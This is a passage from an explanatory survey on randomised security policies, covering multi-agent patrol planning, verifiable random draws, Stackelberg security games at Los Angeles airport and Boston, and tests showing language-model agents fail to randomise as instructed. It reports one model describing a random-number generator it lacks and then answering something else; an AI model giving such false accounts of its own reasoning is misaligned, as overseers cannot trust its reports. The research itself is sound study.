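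*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that if the agents could share every observation, they could plan as a single agent again. But merely being able to send messages may not make planning easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that allowing messages left the worst-case difficulty unchanged in every class of problem they studied.

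### Rolling Down Randomization

Paruchuri and colleagues avoid searching all the joint plans by randomising one agent at a time. Their algorithm is called Rolling Down Randomization (RDR). Suppose the best joint plan earns 100, the operator requires at least 50, and RDR gives up the difference in two equal slices:

1. RDR starts from the best deterministic joint plan it can find, which earns 100.
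2. It keeps drone 2's plan fixed and randomises drone 1 until the team's average reward falls to 75.
3. It keeps drone 1's new decision policy fixed and randomises drone 2 until the reward falls to 50.

With more, thinner slices, the drones continue to take turns. Each turn uses BRLP, the single-agent method that gives every action a minimum probability.

BRLP can do this because a teammate with a fixed decision policy is simply part of the environment, like wind with known probabilities. RDR adds the teammate's history to the state, so drone 1's extended state consists of the mine's position and everything drone 2 has done and observed. If s is the mine's position and h₂ is drone 2's history, the probability of moving to a new extended state when drone 1 takes action a₁ is

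π₂(a₂ | h₂) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × O₂(o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂).

The three factors are the known probabilities that drone 2 takes action a₂, that the mine's position becomes s′, and that drone 2 then observes o₂.

Drone 1 can't see drone 2's history, but it can form a belief about it. Suppose each sensor is right 80% of the time, both drones have used theirs once, and drone 1's reading was "left". Its belief is then:

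| Mine | Drone 2's reading | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 64% |
| Left | Right | 16% |
| Right | Left | 4% |
| Right | Right | 16% |

There is therefore a 68% chance that drone 2 has also read "left". From this and drone 2's decision policy, drone 1 can work out how likely a clash is if it strikes now. So RDR accounts for each drone's randomness when it plans for the other, without any messages between them.

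The number of beliefs to consider grows sixfold with each further step, since there are three actions and two observations. That gives 1,296 at the fifth step, far fewer than 4 × 10²⁹ pairs of plans. But RDR doesn't guarantee the most random joint behaviour, because it never adjusts both drones at once.

### How much randomness the team can afford

Paruchuri and colleagues tested RDR on ten versions of the drone problem. They averaged the entropy of the two drones, assuming the adversary was equally likely to target either. With three steps, the drones reached 1.06 bits when they had to keep 90% of the best reward, and 3.62 bits when they had to keep 50%. Choosing among three actions with equal probability at every step would give 4.75 bits.

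The single drone in the earlier experiments could act completely at random and still earn about half the maximum reward. The team never reached full entropy, because random actions reduced its reward much more. If both drones chose evenly among their three actions, they would strike opposite sides in two steps out of nine and both strike the correct side in only one out of nine.

The penalty for clashing explains part of the gap. In one version with two steps and a 70% reward floor, cutting the penalty to a twelfth of its size raised the entropy from 1.87 to 2.53 bits, where the maximum possible is 3.17.

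The number of slices mattered only up to a point. These results are for two steps:

| Slices | Entropy, keeping 90% of reward | Entropy, keeping 50% | Run time, keeping 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 bits | 1.53 bits | 0.67 s |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.52 | 1.47 s |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.62 | 3.4 s |
| 8 | 0.75 | 2.66 | 7.47 s |

With a single slice, RDR randomises only one drone and leaves the other deterministic, so an adversary could target the predictable one. Two slices let each drone randomise in turn, and further slices add little.

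### Announcing the choice

If the drones can communicate, one can choose at random and tell the other. In the workshop paper *Increasing Security through Communication and Policy Randomization in Multiagent Systems*, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues worked out how to do this with limited bandwidth. One drone, the leader, picks its action and decides whether to announce it, and the follower then picks its own. If the leader stays silent, the follower has to use the same probabilities whatever the leader has chosen. This requirement makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so it is much harder to solve than the single-agent version.

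In the two-agent example, there were four joint actions, so the highest possible entropy was about 2 bits. At an intermediate reward floor, the best policy had an entropy of 1.36 bits without communication and 1.81 bits with plenty of it. Communication made no difference at the highest floor, where the agents had to act deterministically, or with no floor, where clashes were acceptable.

These results assume that the adversary can't detect messages, which encryption alone doesn't ensure. At the highest bandwidth in the experiment, the leader sent a message whenever it chose its first action, about 40% of the time, and sent nothing when it chose its second. An eavesdropper who could tell only whether the leader had sent a message would therefore know which action was coming. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest sending meaningless data in place of silence, but that uses up the bandwidth they were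 trying to save.

An adversary who takes over the follower learns each of the leader's announced actions in advance, and one who takes over the leader can steer both agents.

### Sharing a secret draw

The agents can also agree on their random choices in advance. Bernstein and colleagues use the term "correlation device" for a source of randomness that all agents can read, and note that an operator can draw the numbers beforehand and give them to the agents. Two drones with the same secret list of coin tosses always strike the same side, but an outsider has only a 50% chance of guessing which.

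*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compares ways for a team to coordinate in a simple game. An adversary picks one of two actions, and a team of two wins only if both members pick the same action as the adversary. If they choose independently, they win a quarter of the time. If they use a shared random draw to pick the same action, they win half the time. If a third member can see the adversary's choice and tell the others, they always win.

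In *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016), Basilico, Celli and colleagues proved how much a team can lose when its members randomise independently instead of using a shared random draw. With k members and m actions each, a shared draw can multiply the team's payoff by at most m^(k−1), which is 256 for five members with four actions each. In random games, as opposed to the worst case, Celli and Gatti found that teams lost very little by being unable to communicate during play.

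An adversary who captures one drone carrying the shared list learns the future choices of all the drones, whereas an intercepted message reveals only one choice. The operator can limit the damage by giving out the numbers one day at a time.

An adversary can learn about one agent by watching another, even without stealing anything. If two drones follow the same coin flip, the pair has only 1 bit of entropy, the same as each drone alone, so anyone who sees one turn left knows where the other is going. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) shows that agents who divide up their work have a similar problem. In its example, two rangers guard four areas by choosing at random among three daily schedules. A poacher who checks a single area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded in the afternoon.

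Some leakage is unavoidable when there are too few rangers, because a ranger in one place is missing from another. Xu and colleagues reduce it by choosing among schedules as randomly as possible (with maximum entropy) without changing any area's chance of being guarded. In their simulations, a defence designed for a particular leak did better than this method only when the defender knew exactly which area the attacker was watching, and did worse when the defender was mistaken or the attacker had planted false information.

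### Predictable to peers, unpredictable to outsiders

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) notes that norms depend on shared expectations. An agent that acts at random can fail to meet those expectations even when it intends no harm.

An agent can be predictable to its peers but not to its adversaries only if the two groups see or know different things. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a truck that collects two of four packages, when two are at factory A and two at factory B. A friendly observer can tell which factory each package came from, but an adversary can't. If the truck takes both packages from A, the friend knows which two it has, while the adversary is left with six possible pairs. But an adversary who knew that the truck preferred plans its friend could read would narrow the six pairs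 to two. A secret list of random numbers, shared among peers, works even if the adversary knows the method. However, every peer with the list must be trustworthy, which is rarely true in an open society.

Agents that can't share secrets can still combine norms with randomness. The norm fixes the set of acceptable actions, and each agent picks from that set at random. For example, suppose two agents guard four servers, A to D, and shouldn't both inspect the same one. If each picks any server at random, they choose the same one a quarter of the time. A norm can prevent this by assigning A and B to the first agent and C and D to the second. If each agent then tosses its own coin to choose between its two servers, every server has a 50% chance of inspection.

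The norm also lets an attacker who sees the first agent at A conclude that B is unguarded. If the agents had used a shared draw to choose evenly among all six pairs of servers, each of the other three servers would still have a one-in-three chance of inspection.

Fremont and Seshia (2018) automate this approach in *Reactive Control Improvisation*. Their method takes a hard rule that the agent must always obey, a soft rule that it must obey with at least a given probability, and a cap on the probability of any complete sequence of actions. In one test, a drone on a 7 by 7 grid had to visit four places within 30 moves without hitting another drone. In at least three runs out of four, it also had to avoid visiting any of those places twice. The program found a policy under which no route had a probability above 2.2 × 10⁻¹², whatever the other drone did. But the cap applies to whole routes, so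 the next move can still be easy to guess.

The rules limit how low the cap can be. If no route may have a probability above 20%, at least five acceptable routes must remain open whatever an opponent does. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) replaces the cap with an entropy requirement and allows for chance events in the environment.

A designer who wants unpredictable agents should avoid unnecessary restrictions. In the ring of vehicles that Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe, the strict law leaves a vehicle no choice, so its behaviour has no entropy. The minimal law sometimes lets the vehicle rest, which allows up to 1 bit of entropy per step.

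### Auditing a random choice

If a norm requires an agent to choose at random, somebody has to be able to check that it did. Suppose an agent must inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. A single choice can't show whether the agent complied, since any server could have come up by chance. An auditor can count choices over time, but if the agent inspects one server 30% of the time instead of 25%, the auditor needs about 600 observations for a good chance of noticing. By counting, the auditor also can't detect an agent that follows a prearranged sequence with the right frequencies and has given a copy to an attacker.

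It is better to check how the agent made the draw. When the choice can be public, as when an auditor picks which of last month's logs to examine, the auditor can publish the full list and then wait for a random number from a public source. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a version that uses a random-number service run by NIST, the US standards institute. The seed is Hash(S ‖ R), where S is the published statement and R is a number the service releases later. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody could have arranged the list to suit the result.

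A patrol can't use this method because the attacker would learn the result as soon as the agent did. The patrol needs a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) has each party choose a number and publish a hash of the number combined with a long random mask. The hash fixes the number, and the mask stops others from finding it by trying every possible number.

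A patrol agent could do the same with an auditor. Suppose there are four servers, numbered 0 to 3, and the agent commits to 3. The auditor then sends it the number 2. The sum is 5, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the agent inspects server 1. Afterwards it reveals its number and the mask, and the auditor checks them against the hash. The agent couldn't steer the result, because it committed before it knew the auditor's number. Provided the agent chose its own number at random, neither the auditor nor an eavesdropper could predict the result.

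The agent could still cheat by reporting a fault whenever it disliked the result. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) discusses the same problem in joint lotteries, where the last person to reveal a number can work out the outcome first and withhold the number. One remedy is to collect deposits in advance and keep the deposit of anyone who fails to reveal. For a patrol, the norm would have to treat a missing inspection or a missing number as a breach.

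Agents that make many draws can use a verifiable random function instead of a new commitment each time. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the function's output, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The agent registers its public key in advance, applies the function to the date and the auditor's number, and publishes a proof of the output after the inspection. Teammates who share the secret key get the same output, so an auditor can check a shared draw too.

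These methods verify the draw, but the auditor needs the servers' own logs to confirm that the agent followed it. Neither the proof nor the logs would show whether the agent had told an attacker the result in advance.

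## What changes when the defender knows what the adversary wants?

CREATE's *Security via Strategic Randomization*, a project summary from a US research centre on terrorism risk, recommends maximum-entropy policies when the defender knows nothing about the adversary's aims, and game theory when the defender has partial information. The example of a guard with two gates shows why the extra information matters.

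Suppose an attacker would gain 3 by getting through the first gate and 1 by getting through the second, but nothing at a guarded gate. One guard can watch only one gate at a time. If he watches the first with probability p, an attack there earns 3(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the second earns p. The attacker picks whichever is larger. Raising p makes the first gate less attractive and the second more so, so the guard does best where the two are equal:

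3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.75.

| Time at the first gate | Entropy | Chance of guessing the guard's position | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 50% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 75% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 bits | 100% | 1 |

The even split has the highest entropy and the worst result. A guard who never leaves the first gate is completely predictable, but still loses less than one who picks a gate by tossing a coin.

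Some targets may not be worth protecting. If there were a third gate worth 0.5, the guard should never go there, because an attacker would gain less from it than the 0.75 available elsewhere. If the guard divided his time equally among all three gates, the attacker could gain 2 at the first.

### Committing to probabilities the attacker can see

The two gates are a small Stackelberg security game. In such a game, the defender first commits to a mixed strategy for covering a set of targets. The attacker observes the probabilities, but not the day's draw, and then chooses a target. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give each side two payoffs per target, one if the target is covered and one if it isn't. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, so the game need not be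 zero-sum. For example, an attacker may value the publicity from a failed attack that does the defender little harm.

The guard can publish the 75% figure, because an attacker who knows it gains 0.75 on average at either gate, and one who doesn't know it can't do better. Only each day's random choice of gate has to stay secret. If the attacker always knew where the guard was standing, he would gain 1 on the 75% of days when the first gate was guarded and 3 on the other days, for an average of 1.5.

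When the game isn't zero-sum, publishing the probabilities can actually help the defender. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, illustrate this with a game in which the leader commits first and the follower responds. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

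If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 2. But suppose the leader commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b. The follower now averages 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so it plays d, and the leader averages 3.5. If the leader instead plays a with probability just under two-thirds, the follower still plays d and the leader's average rises to almost 3.67.

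If a follower with several equally good replies picks the one the leader prefers, commitment can't make the leader worse off, because the leader could always commit to the strategy it would have used in a simultaneous game. But the follower has to believe the commitment. Once the follower has settled on d, the leader would earn more by playing a every time, and a follower who suspected this would go back to c. A defender therefore has to stick to its published probabilities long enough for attackers to observe them, or prove that it follows them, for instance by having its draws audited.

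### Several kinds of attacker

A defender usually faces more than one kind of attacker. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, each type of attacker has its own payoffs, and the defender knows how likely each type is but not which one it faces. Suppose 80% of attackers value the two gates at 3 and 1, and the other 20% value them at 1 and 3. Guarding the first gate 75% of the time is still best. The first type then gains 0.75 on average and the second 2.25, for a weighted average of 1.05.

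The best strategy stays the same as long as the first type is more common than the second. When the second becomes more common, the best strategy jumps to guarding the first gate only 25% of the time. So the defender needs only a rough idea of the mix of attackers, except when the two types are almost equally common.

With a single type of attacker, the defender can find the best commitment by solving one linear programme for each possible attack. Each programme finds the best strategy among those that make the attacker prefer a particular target. With the original two gates, the attacker prefers the first when p is at most 0.75 and the second when p is at least 0.75. Both programmes give p = 0.75.

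Finding the defender's best policy is much harder when the adversary could be one of several types, because the defender has to consider every combination of the types' choices. With eight targets, four types can respond in 8⁴ = 4,096 ways, and fourteen types in about 4.4 trillion. The problem is NP-hard, like designing a useful social law.

In 2007, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues proposed a shortcut called ASAP in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries*. It considers only probabilities that are multiples of 1/k, where the designer chooses the whole number k. With k = 3, for example, a patrol might take one route two-thirds of the time and a second route the remaining third. Such strategies are easy for an organisation to understand and carry out. ASAP also treats each attacker type separately, which avoids listing every combination of the different types'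 actions.

A larger k makes the grid finer but doesn't always improve the result. For the two gates, k = 4 allows the exact solution, while the attacker can gain 1 with k = 3 and 0.8 with k = 5.

The exact method, DOBSS, followed in 2008. It finds the defender's probabilities and every type's best response in a single optimisation. Let xᵢ be the probability of the defender's action i, and let Cˡᵢⱼ be what attacker type l gains from attack j when the defender takes that action. A variable qˡⱼ equals 1 if type l chooses attack j and 0 otherwise, and each type chooses exactly one attack. The central constraint is

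0 ≤ aˡ − Σᵢ Cˡᵢⱼ xᵢ ≤ (1 − qˡⱼ) M,

where M is a very large number. The left-hand inequality makes aˡ at least as large as type l's gain from any attack. For the chosen attack, the right-hand side is zero, so that attack must earn exactly aˡ and is therefore a best response. For every other attack, the right-hand side is too large to have any effect.

The defender's reward contains products of x and q, which a linear solver can't handle. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable and adds constraints that keep it consistent with x and q. This produces a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For four types and eight targets, one programme with 32 yes-or-no variables replaces 4,096 separate programmes. In the worst case, a solver may still have to examine every combination of targets, but it can usually rule out large groups at once.

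Paruchuri and colleagues compared the methods on simulated patrols of a few houses, with robbers who valued the contents differently. With three houses, DOBSS handled 14 types of robber in under 10 seconds. Two older methods, which needed the full list of combinations, handled only seven types in half an hour. ASAP took 62% longer than DOBSS on average in the larger tests, and with seven houses it wrongly reported that about 20% of the problems had no solution. With four houses, its average reward was 13.3% below the optimum, though this average counts a reward of zero whenever ASAP wrongly reported that there was no solution.

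### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

DOBSS became the core of ARMOR, a program that has scheduled vehicle checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007 and dog patrols in its eight terminals since November 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes how it works. The airport police enter the number of checkpoints or dog teams available, the time slots and the number of days to schedule. ARMOR also uses traffic and passenger volumes, because heavy traffic makes it harder to spot an attacker at a checkpoint. Security experts estimate the payoffs for each type of attacker, such as a well-financed terrorist or a smuggler.

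ARMOR builds and solves a separate game for each time slot, then draws a schedule from the solution. For example, if the police can staff two of three checkpoints, A, B and C, and C matters least, the solution might be to staff A and B with probability 70%, A and C with 15%, and B and C with 15%. Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint when they have special information. ARMOR warns them if they force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one, because frequent overrides would distort the calculated probabilities.

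According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police staffed one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence before ARMOR. Anyone who recorded the sequence could predict the next day's location. Under ARMOR, a larger security budget allowed the police to staff several checkpoints and move them during the day. A simple comparison of the airport before and after 2007 would therefore mix the effect of randomisation with that of extra staff.

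Most of the numerical evidence for ARMOR comes from its own model. Pita and colleagues compared its schedules with uniformly random ones, assuming that the attacker knows the probabilities and responds optimally. On one Friday, six dog teams assigned uniformly gave the police a score of −1.47, while three teams assigned by ARMOR gave them 1.37. A uniform schedule wastes some of the dogs because it protects the least important terminal as much as the most important one. But DOBSS maximises the score used in this comparison, so it couldn't have lost with equal numbers of teams. Its win with half as many shows how much weighting the targets could matter if the payoffs are right, but the comparison doesn't test the payoffs.

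Experiments with people provide a more independent test. Volunteers played a game in which they tried to steal gold from pirates, and were paid according to their results. The researchers varied the payoffs and how much the players could observe, from nothing to the exact probabilities. ARMOR's method did better than uniform randomisation in every condition. This suggests the method works against human opponents, but the volunteers weren't terrorists and knew the payoffs.

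### Did the schedules reduce attacks?

We can't answer this question from the airport's records. Taylor and colleagues list seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints in January 2009 that turned up firearms. They don't give comparable figures for the old schedule, and nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints. Carrying a gun to an airport also doesn't prove that someone planned an attack. Police leaders told Newsweek and a congressional committee that ARMOR had made travellers safer, and outside experts from Israel judged it a key part of the airport's defences. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that the deployment was not a controlled experiment.

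Successful deterrence is particularly hard to measure because it leaves no record. Switching the system off on some days would allow a comparison, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. *Security Applications* (2009), which describes lessons from these deployments, also concludes that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible.

The same problem affects the air marshals, who guard US flights and used a related scheduling program called IRIS. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) lacked data on the marshals' effectiveness, as KJZZ reported in *GAO* (2017). GAO (2024) lists a recommendation on the effectiveness of aviation security measures as closed, which means that the TSA has dealt with the recommendation but doesn't show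 that the marshals have prevented attacks. Nobody can measure how much IRIS contributed to the programme's effect without a way to measure that effect.

There is better evidence that these systems change patrols. PROTECT has scheduled Coast Guard boats in the port of Boston since 2011. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that PROTECT eliminated the patterns in earlier schedules and sent more patrols to high-value sites. A Coast Guard team that plays the role of attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews reported more illegal activity after the change, but they had received new patrol guidance at the same time, and more reports could mean either more crime or better detection.

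Fare evasion on trains is common enough to count, so it is a more promising subject for field tests. In *Security Games in the Field*, Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues carried out an initial study of transit patrols that dealt with fare evasion, terrorism and other crime. Even for fare evasion, the number of people caught measures detection rather than how many decided to buy a ticket. In trials on the Los Angeles Metro, officers often stopped to write citations or make arrests, missed the next train on their schedule, and then had no instructions for the rest of the patrol.

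None of these deployments provides direct evidence of fewer attacks. The case for them depends on calculations, laboratory games, improved patrol patterns and expert opinion. That evidence is enough to prefer them to a repeating sequence, but not to estimate how many attacks they have prevented.

### When the payoffs are guesses

The experts' payoff estimates may be wrong, which can cause the defender large losses. Suppose the guard thinks the second gate is worth 1 to the attacker, but it is really worth 3. If the guard follows the game-theoretic solution and stands at the first gate 75% of the time, the attacker can gain 2.25 on average at the second, compared with 1.5 under the even split. The game-theoretic solution remains better as long as the second gate is worth less than 2 to the attacker, twice the guard's estimate.

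If the guard knows only that the second gate is worth between 1 and 2, he can prepare for the worst case by solving 3(1 − p) = 2p. He then watches the first gate 60% of the time, and the attacker's expected gain is at most 1.2. If either gate might be worth 3, the same reasoning gives the even split, so maximum entropy is the right choice here only when the guard has no reason to think the attacker values one gate more than the other.

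Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. When they quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the strategies stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This test was fairly mild, because it multiplied every loss by the same factor and left the attackers' preferences unchanged. Pita and colleagues ran a test with two types of attacker and found that the best probabilities stayed constant as the share of one type varied from 10% to 90%.

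A defender can also plan without knowing the attacker's payoffs. If an attack would cost the guard's employer 3 at the first gate and 1 at the second, watching the first gate 75% of the time limits the average loss to 0.75, whatever the attacker wants. But this may be too cautious. If the attacker cares only about the second gate, for example, the guard could prevent every loss by staying there.

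### Attackers who make mistakes or see little

Real attackers don't calculate their best response perfectly. In a zero-sum game, their mistakes can't hurt a defender who uses the optimal strategy. An attacker who misjudges the two gates still gains at most 0.75. In other games, an attacker may mistakenly choose a target where the defender loses more, so the defender needs a model of how attackers choose.

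PROTECT uses the quantal response model, in which better targets attract more attacks but any target may be attacked. An attacker chooses target t with a probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is his expected gain there. At λ = 0, every target is equally likely, and as λ grows, he comes closer to always choosing the best one. Coast Guard experts suggested a broad range for λ, and PROTECT's designers chose 1.5 because it worked best across that range in simulations.

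With λ = 1.5, the guard in the two-gate example would watch the first gate about 84% of the time. That reduces the attacker's average gain from 0.75 to 0.71, but a fully rational attacker would go to the second gate and gain 0.84. So the guard benefits only slightly from assuming that the attacker makes mistakes, and loses more than that if the assumption is wrong. The trade-off was more favourable in simulations of Boston's port, where PROTECT did better than a strategy designed for perfectly rational attackers over most of the plausible range of λ. PROTECT also did better when crews didn't follow the schedule exactly.

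An attacker may also know little about the defender's probabilities, for instance because undercover officers are hard to observe. The standard model is then a game in which both sides move at once, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing only its own. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender often doesn't need to know which model applies. If a patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group, the best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so it works equally well against an attacker who has observed nothing.

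Air marshals' schedules may not meet this condition, because marshals fly round trips and can't always cover one flight without the other. In simulations, the result still held in almost all such games. It failed much more often when the attacker could strike several targets at once.

### When part of the day's assignment leaks

An attacker gains more from learning part of the actual guard assignment than from learning the probabilities used to draw it. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) consider a defender with two guards and four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if the target is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. With no leak, the defender should guard targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each, and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each, which gives it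 an average payoff of 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 is guarded. The combinations of targets now matter as well as how often the defender guards each one:

| Plan | Result without a leak | Result with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, otherwise 3 and 4 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Use all six pairs, with the same coverage of each target | 0 | −0.89 |
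| Always guard 1, and share the other guard among 2, 3 and 4 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Under the first plan, seeing target 1 reveals the whole assignment. The second plan, which uses the pairs with carefully chosen probabilities, leaves the attacker less certain about the other targets. The third is the best possible if target 1 always leaks, because the attacker learns nothing from seeing a target that is always guarded. But with this plan the defender loses 0.33 even when there is no leak. Of these three plans, the second is best if the chance of a leak is below 37.5%, and the third if it is higher.

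Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general once assignments can leak. If leaks can come only from a small, known group of targets, one of the main steps can be computed efficiently. If the defender doesn't know where a leak might occur, it can first use the payoffs to decide how often to guard each target, then randomise over combinations of targets with maximum entropy, as in the later method for rangers and poachers. Entropy is useful again because it no longer affects how much protection each target gets.

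Frequent leaks can make randomisation counterproductive. If the attacker learns the guard's position before he strikes, and this happens on more than a third of days, the guard with two gates should stop randomising and stay at the first. The attacker then gains 1 every day, whereas under the 75% strategy he would gain 0.75 on days without a leak and 1.5 on days with one.

### Language models and attackers who learn

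*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using these games to allocate limited resources for overseeing AI systems when some of the people involved may be adversaries. In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), the leader and follower are language models, each reasoning from a prompt. The leader sends a message and the follower responds. One application is spearphishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular victim.

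In this version, each player's choice comes from the model's output probabilities, not from an exact calculation of the best response. A defender therefore has to estimate how a particular model will behave with a particular prompt, and the estimate may become useless when the attacker changes either. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) adds that such agents can improve their strategies over repeated encounters, for instance through reinforcement learning.

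An attacker can't beat the 75% strategy at the two gates by learning. As long as the draws are independent and secret, a person or a language model gains an average of 0.75 at either gate.

A defender who also learns can be easier to exploit. Suppose the guard tries to infer the gates' values from past attacks. The attacker could strike only at the second gate until the guard decided it was the valuable one and began watching it 75% of the time. An attack on the first gate would then earn 2.25. The attacker would lose nothing by this deception, because under the original strategy he expects the same gain from either gate. To avoid being deceived, the guard can base his probabilities on what his employer would lose at each gate, which the attacker can't change by choosing where to strike.

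## Can language-model agents act at random?

The guard's 75% strategy protects the two gates only if he really chooses his position at random each day. A conventional program does this by calling a random-number generator. A language-model agent usually writes down its choice instead, and it may settle on the wrong probabilities, or have the right ones but fail to choose according to them.

### Why sampled words are not sampled actions

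Language models do use randomness. They write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, and the surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The probability of token i is proportional to

e^(zᵢ/T),

where zᵢ is its score and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads them out.

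An agent told to choose evenly among four servers may not do so, because it draws its answer according to the model's scores for "A", "B", "C" and "D", and nothing forces those scores to be equal. Gu and colleagues add that tokens rarely correspond to actions one to one. For example, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token. A model that reasons before answering may also settle on a server during the reasoning, so the final letter is already decided when the model writes it.

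Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o target probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for another, and asked for one choice per call. For some targets, they measured a gap of more than 14 between the top two scores. At temperature 1, a gap of 14 makes the first option e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as likely as the second. A 70:30 split would require a temperature of about 16.5 (the solution to e^(14/T) = 7/3), but the interface they used allows at most 2.

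Such a high temperature would also garble everything else the model writes. When Gu and colleagues raised it as high as 10, the choices still failed statistical tests, and many answers no longer followed the requested format.

### The server patrol test

Gu and colleagues tested the four-server patrol on three Gemini models. The prompt told the model to inspect exactly one server and to give each an equal probability, so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit it. Each model received the prompt in 1,024 independent calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro made these choices:

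| Server | Requested | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.2% |
| B | 25% | 29.7% |
| C | 25% | 70.0% |
| D | 25% | 0.1% |

Equal probabilities would have limited the attacker to a 75% success rate. Across the three models, the best attack would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

The attacker wouldn't have to watch for long. With these frequencies, there is a 94% chance that the agent checks neither A nor D in its first 20 inspections. If it chose every server with equal probability, the chance of it missing a given server for that long would be 0.3%.

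The prompt supplied the correct probabilities, so this was purely a failure to carry them out. Other tests found the same failure. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time, in effect returning the more likely answer instead of sampling. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions. When each sample came from a separate, independent request, ten models failed on all 15.

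### Where the biases come from

Language models can be biased towards particular answers. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. The order of the options can also bias a model's choice. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose evenly among "left, right, up, down, fire", and it favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right".

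Reasoning doesn't remove these biases. In one trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running an internal random-number generator, which it doesn't have, reported a result of 3, and then answered 8. Turning reasoning off didn't help either, and Qwen3-8B then answered 42 every time.

Much of the problem arises after a model's initial training on text, when developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Gu and colleagues compared two such models with their base versions, which had received only the initial training. When asked for a random digit, each of the further-trained models gave a single digit a probability of more than 65%, while the base versions gave every digit between 5% and 14%.

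At each stage of OLMo-2's training, Jang and colleagues measured the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the target distribution. This share rose from 24% in the base model to 32%, 41% and finally 44% over the next three stages. Further training on ordinary text and code does not explain the rise, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra such tokens did slightly better than its base model. Yang and Zhang suspect that developers cause the problem by rewarding models for giving the one correct answer to each question.

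The difference between base and post-trained models matters against an adversary. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had models play hide-and-seek against a program that knew the probability of each hiding place and searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would escape in about 86% of rounds. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters escaped in 75.5%, but the version trained to follow instructions escaped in 31%. In rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, so an opponent could use the last result to judge how predictable the next move would be. Base models are still not random enough for a patrol, and they are harder to direct than post-trained models.

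### Choosing a mix and carrying it out

Joshua Foster's experiments in *Do Language Models Mix?* test the two abilities separately. They cover three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three that anyone can download and run (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning).

The first test was a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In one variant, the two players' earnings in dollars were as follows, with Row's first:

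| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

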